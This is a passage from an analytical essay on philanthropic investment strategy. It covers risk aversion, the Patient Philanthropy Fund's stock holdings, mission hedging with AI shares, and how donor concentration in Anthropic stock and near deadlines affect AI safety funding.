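| Fully like stocks | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Outside income therefore justifies extra risk only if it behaves less like stocks than the cause's ideal overall portfolio does. If it behaves just like stocks, the cause already has too much exposure to them, and a donor would ideally bet against stocks.

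Trammell expects outside income to behave much like stocks, because people have less to give when the economy is doing badly. He thinks this is especially true in effective altruism, where an unusually large share of new money comes from tech startup founders. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff has since forecast hundreds of billions of dollars in new giving, largely from holders of OpenAI and Anthropic shares.

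Outside income is also risky because a cause may fall out of fashion with donors, whatever the market does. A donor who treats the 7 units as bonds and puts 200% of her money in stocks will lose all 3 of her own units if the market halves. That is tolerable if the 7 units still arrive, but if they don't, the cause has no money. Trammell wants donors to hold enough safe assets to pay for the most important projects in that situation.

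Simon granted that outside income is more volatile than wages, but he thought it was still a reason to take more risk. He argued that if effective altruism proves to be a fad, that is probably because it deserved less money, so a shortage would matter less. This holds only if donors leave for good reasons, and a cause can go out of fashion while its work is still valuable. He also noted that the movement's funding had grown much faster than a typical salary. However, growth doesn't make outside income safer. If the cause expected 17 units of outside income instead of 7, it should hold 400% in stocks if that income behaved like bonds and still none if it behaved like stocks.

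### Whether need rises when markets fall

Trammell's case for caution also relies on the claim that a crash leaves the people donors want to help in greater need, which is harder to establish than that donors themselves lose money. In his example of malaria in Kenya, a global boom lets governments and other donors spend more on treatment and prevention. Wages in Nairobi also rise, which pushes up the price of rural farm produce, so rural Kenyans eat better and are less likely to die if they catch malaria. An extra dollar then does slightly less good than it would in a slump.

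Trammell knows of no good estimate of this effect. GiveWell's figures for the cost of saving a life can't provide one, because they are based on studies from earlier years and don't closely reflect current conditions. He concedes that the effect is probably weaker for the world's poorest people, whose incomes depend less on the global economy, and that government spending may even rise in a recession.

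Dickens told him of contrary evidence from Elroy Dimson and colleagues in 2005 and Jay Ritter in 2012, who found that stock returns and economic growth were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated. Although Simon disagreed with Trammell, he didn't think Ritter's result was relevant, because it came from comparing countries. Even if shareholders in a fast-growing country earn poor returns, a worldwide stock market crash can still coincide with a worldwide economic slump.

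Trammell replied by offering the researchers a bet. If global stocks return 10% a year for the next 30 years, he expects the world economy to be larger than it is now, and if they return minus 10% a year, he expects it to be smaller. He would probably win, but that would be little evidence of how strongly stock returns and the size of the economy are correlated. At minus 10% a year, stocks would lose 96% of their value over the 30 years, and in most less extreme cases the world economy would probably grow. Trammell acknowledged that the correlation was central to his argument and left it for later research.

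Favaloro doubted a year-to-year connection because the rural poor depend on their own governments, foreign aid and the food they grow themselves, and he didn't think any of these follow the markets as closely as a 60/40 portfolio does. Food that people grow themselves supplies about half of the calories eaten in rural Africa. The connection he expected over decades is also imperfect. American stocks did better in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1970s and 2000s, but poorer countries grew faster in the 1970s and 2000s.

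He also argued that long-run correlations matter little for most charitable money. A foundation that earns 7% a year and spends 7% a year will have spent about three-quarters of its present assets within 20 years, so only the remaining quarter needs to follow Trammell's advice. That reasoning doesn't apply to a patient philanthropist who keeps all her money for decades.

When investors supply little of a cause's money, how much they should hold in stocks depends heavily on how the rest of its funding behaves. If donors' investments supply 10% of a cause's resources and the other 90% never change, the donors would need 600% in stocks to give the whole cause the risk of a 60/40 portfolio. If the other 90% already behave like a 60/40 portfolio, the donors should hold 60% in stocks. Favaloro considered whether donors should take extra risk to balance safer sources of funding, but rejected the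 idea because he distrusted such models.

### How the Patient Philanthropy Fund invests

Trammell helped develop the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which is for donors who want to wait before giving, and sits on its management committee. Founders Pledge, a charity that began by helping technology entrepreneurs give away money from selling their companies, launched the fund in November 2021. The fund may keep donations for centuries, and makes only very small grants until it finds an exceptional need or opportunity. It has about $3.25 million invested, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page.

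All of that money appears to be in stocks. Founders Pledge reported in *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) that the fund had bought a Vanguard global stock index fund, as its investment committee advised in 2021. By 2024 its investments were worth about 30% more than donors had put in. Founders Pledge plans to add actively managed and "mission-aligned" investments once the fund reaches $10 million.

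This is riskier than Trammell's 2023 advice to invest roughly as foundations do, with about 70% in equity, but it fits his earlier views better. Founders Pledge (2020) cited his work when it first proposed the fund, and listed earning the market's premium for risk as one possible benefit, if altruists should weigh risk differently from other investors.

The portfolio also fits the fund's purpose poorly. Trammell told Vox that the fund would do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding", as Philip Rojc (2021) reported in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace “Patient Philanthropy”*. If funding fell because a market crash halved stock prices, the fund's $3.25 million would shrink to about $1.6 million just when other donors had less to give. The fund would have about $2.1 million if it held 70% stocks and 30% cash, and the full $3.25 million if it held only cash.

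The philanthropic fund is tiny compared with the rest of philanthropy, so by Trammell's rule its ideal holding depends on what other donors own. If they already have too much in stocks, it should hold no stocks, even through a global index fund. An index fund would at least avoid staking everything on the companies of a few donors.

Rojc called the fund superfluous because foundations and wealthy donors already have trillions of dollars invested and lack only the will to spend it in a crisis. Adding a few million dollars of the same stocks does little to answer him. A reserve that kept its value in a crash would at least offer something most of those endowments can't, though it would have to grow far larger to replace much of what they lost.

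## What the advice implies for funding AI safety

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Donors to this cause are unusual in that much of their money comes from the industry whose risks they want to reduce. Trammell's 2023 essay includes a model of spending on existential risk and briefly discusses two ways AI might change how a donor should invest, but it doesn't offer a portfolio designed for these donors.

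### Why a richer field should be more cautious

Trammell imagines a set of safeguards against an existential catastrophe, meaning one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. Each is equally likely to fail, and they fail independently. Every unit of money buys another safeguard, so it multiplies the remaining risk by the same fraction, p. If the risk with no spending at all is b, then after x units of spending the chance of survival is 1 − bpˣ, and relative risk aversion is

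η = x·|ln p|

η does not depend on the starting risk b, and it rises in proportion to spending. In a hypothetical example, each $100 million cuts the remaining risk by 10%.

| Total spending | η | Share in stocks under Merton's formula | Value of an extra dollar if spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.05 | about 240% | 1.7 times as high |
| $2.4 billion | 2.5 | about 100% | 3.5 times as high |
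| $4 billion | 4.2 | about 60% | 8.2 times as high |

The field holds about $2.4 billion of stocks in every row, so once it has more than that, it should put the rest in bonds. These portfolio shares are only a local approximation, because Merton assumed that η stays constant, and here it changes with every gain or loss.

These results also depend heavily on p, the share of the remaining risk that each $100 million removes. If p is only 1%, η at $4 billion is 0.4 and the formula gives a stock allocation of more than 600%. Trammell concludes that η could be arbitrarily high or low. A donor who thinks that 10% and 1% are equally likely should use an η of about 1.1 at $4 billion, which is much closer to the η for 1% than to the η for 10%. This is because $4 billion has already removed almost all the risk if p is 10%, so most of the value of extra money comes from the case where p is 1%. The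 model therefore supports cautious investing in a well-funded field only if donors are fairly sure that their money works well.

### Whether safety money is worth more in an AI boom

Mission hedging means holding assets that pay off when money for one's cause is most useful. For AI safety, the obvious candidates are shares in AI companies. Trammell suggests that stocks may boom when AI is advancing fast, and that safety money may do more good then because the danger is near, which would be a reason to hold more stocks. But he also suggests that a boom may be a sign that AI is raising economic growth without getting out of control, in which case safety money matters less and donors should hold fewer. He said that he hadn't thought about the question much, and he took no firm side.

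The economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, built the first formal model of mission hedging. In it, a foundation wants to reduce some harmful activity. It invests its endowment, an event changes both the amount of harm and the value of its investments, and it then spends everything on reducing the harm. If the foundation moves a little money from asset k to asset j, its expected success changes by

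E[U]·E[rⱼ − rₖ] + (βⱼ − βₖ)·Cov(U, rₘ − r) + Cov(U, εⱼ − εₖ)

where

- U is the good that an extra dollar does, which depends on how events turn out;
- rⱼ and rₖ are the returns on the two assets, rₘ is the market's return and r is the safe return;
- β is how strongly an asset moves with the market;
- ε is the part of an asset's return that is particular to it;
- E is an average, and Cov measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.

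The three terms cover expected return, market risk and idiosyncratic risk. Ordinary investors try to diversify away idiosyncratic risk, but a foundation should want it in a company that does well exactly when the foundation needs money. Roth Tran's example is a charity that fights lung cancer and buys tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares go up and the charity has more to spend.

This works only if an extra dollar does more good when there is more harm. It does if, for example, the foundation's work removes a fixed proportion of the harm, as when an advertising campaign persuades one smoker in ten to quit. Trammell's safeguards also work this way, although he doesn't make the connection. If an AI boom doubles the starting risk b, an extra dollar does twice as much good, but if the boom means that AI is under control, b falls and the dollar does less good.

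Dickens applied the idea to AI in 2022, in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. He assumed that the value of money for AI safety rises in proportion to AI progress, and compared AI stocks with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Which was the better investment depended mainly on how unpredictable AI progress is and how closely share prices follow it. Using company revenues, AI test scores and forecasts, he estimated the standard deviation of yearly progress at between 4% and 20%.

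Share prices followed AI progress poorly. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with AI test scores, hardly better than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Dickens doubted that even a carefully chosen set of stocks could do better than about 0.5. Hedging beats a global portfolio of stocks and bonds once the correlation reaches 0.25 if the standard deviation of progress is 20%, or 0.5 if it is 10%. Hedging always did worse than the more ambitious portfolio that Dickens prefers. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move more money into mission hedging.

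His result depends heavily on his belief that donors borrow too little, which makes borrowing to buy a diversified portfolio look very attractive. He accepts that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge. If Trammell is right that donors already take enough risk, they gain little from borrowing, so hedging looks better by comparison.

Dickens's data also predate the AI boom. In 2022 AI was a small part of Google's business, and the few companies that worked only on AI were young. Shares in a specialised AI developer should follow AI progress more closely than anything he could test.

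Buying AI shares might also speed up the technology the donor worries about, which Dickens counts as a possible reason not to hedge. Roth Tran found little evidence that purchases on the ordinary stock market have such effects unless they are enormous. In one model she cites, environmentally minded investors had to make up at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company before it would clean up.

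### Whether markets underrate AI

A donor might also buy stocks because she thinks they are too cheap. Trammell believes there is a good chance that AI will dramatically speed up economic growth. Many supporters of effective altruism agree, but he thinks few academic economists do. If share prices reflect the economists' view, they may be too low. Trammell used to think that people who expected to beat the market were almost always mistaken. By 2023 he thought donors with unusual knowledge of AI could reasonably expect a moderate advantage, and he counted this as a reason to take more risk.

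Under Merton's formula, a donor with an η of 4.25 should hold 60% of her portfolio in stocks if she expects them to return 6% a year, and 84% if she expects 8%. This reason to hold more stocks is separate from mission hedging, because it applies even if returns are unrelated to when her cause needs money. Dickens calculated that if AI stocks beat the market by one percentage point a year, they would look better than a global portfolio even on assumptions unfavourable to hedging. To look better than his preferred portfolio, they would need to beat the market by 3 to 10 points.

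In a later essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell argued that once machines can replace human labour entirely, almost all income will go to the owners of capital, who have historically received 20% to 40% of it in rich countries. He was less sure of this when he spoke to Patel in June 2026. He still expected people to keep finding new machine-made things to buy, which would keep the share they spend on human services small, but he said that "it could go either way".

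The essay supports the idea that AI will make capital more productive, but it gives reasons to doubt that buying stocks is the way to benefit. Trammell and Patel expect an index fund's dividends to rise, but they say stock prices may fall. This could happen if faster growth pushes up interest rates, which would make future dividends worth less today. A patient philanthropist who spends only the dividends for a century could ignore the fall in prices, but an AI safety donor who has to sell her shares within a few years would get less for them.

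They also expect the largest gains to go to young private companies that most investors can't buy into. Private companies already hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. The companies' founders, employees and private backers are best placed to benefit, and some of them are the donors AI safety may come to depend on.

### When the donors own the AI companies

All seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was valued at $965 billion. At that price, every 1% of Anthropic that the founders own between them adds about $7.7 billion to the pledge. They haven't promised this money to AI safety, and the amount would halve if Anthropic's value did.

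Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June (Garfinkle, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, 2026). A listing should make it easier for the founders to sell shares and diversify, but buyers may still take heavy selling by founders as a bad sign.

Trammell's 2023 essay doesn't apply his rule about the collective portfolio to shares in AI companies, but the rule implies that if much of a cause's money depends on these companies, its other donors should avoid AI stocks and ideally own things that do well when AI companies do badly. An ordinary index fund only partly avoids this exposure, because broad funds hold Google and Amazon, which both own stakes in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14% and Amazon's at $135 billion to $160 billion.

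Mission hedging and mispricing may be reasons to hold AI shares. Suppose AI shares are equally likely to double or halve, and a small donor is choosing between them and cash. In a boom, other donors are richer, which lowers the value of an extra dollar, but the danger is also greater, which may raise it. The table shows how many times more valuable a dollar would have to be in the boom than in the slump, if funding were the same in both, for AI shares to beat cash.

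| η | Other donors hold only AI shares | Other donors hold half AI shares, half cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 4 |

These figures already allow for an expected gain of 25% on AI shares. A donor who thinks the market underrates AI would expect a higher gain, so a smaller difference in danger would justify buying them. Even so, at an η of 2 or more, only a very strong link between booms and danger would justify buying AI shares for a cause that already depends on them for all its money. Buying them is much easier to justify if the cause depends on them for only half.

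It also matters which AI shares the donors own. Anthropic could lose its customers to a rival while AI advances just as fast. The cause would then lose much of its funding, but the danger would be as great as before. In Roth Tran's terms, Anthropic's idiosyncratic risk is useful to an AI safety donor only to the extent that the company does well when AI becomes more dangerous. A donor who wants to hedge against rapid progress should therefore choose AI companies that the cause's other donors don't own.

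### How a near deadline changes spending

Many AI safety funders think the decisive years are close, unlike a donor who plans to wait for centuries. In Merton's model, a deadline changes how fast a donor should spend but not the share of her money she should hold in stocks.

Under Trammell's figures for returns, a donor with an η of 2 who doesn't discount future good should spend about 2.1% of her wealth a year if she has no end date. If her money will be useless after ten years, she should start by spending at a rate of about 11% a year, or about 21% if it will be useless after five. If she doesn't know the date but thinks there is a 10% chance each year that her money becomes useless, she should spend about 7% a year.

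When Trammell spoke to Wiblin and colleagues around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, he advised patient donors not to spend heavily on it, because he expected most of the damage to be over within a few years. He thought they should wait until they were richer or until a crisis came with unusually long-lasting effects. A patient donor who thinks AI could permanently decide humanity's future can therefore fund AI safety now and still be following his advice.

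The share of wealth in stocks stays the same only if the deadline is unrelated to investment returns, and for AI the two may be closely linked. If AI advances faster than expected, AI stocks may rise sharply, but the donor also has less time to spend her gains. Dickens tested a version of his model in which wealth grows until transformative AI arrives, and he found no reasonable assumptions under which mission hedging came out ahead. AI stocks would have to rise well before the deadline for the money to pay for useful research.

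A donor who spends a fifth of her wealth each year also has grantees who rely on her, so Trammell's point about the harm of sudden cuts fully applies to her. She has good reason to keep the next year or two of grants in cash, even if she holds the rest of her wealth in stocks.
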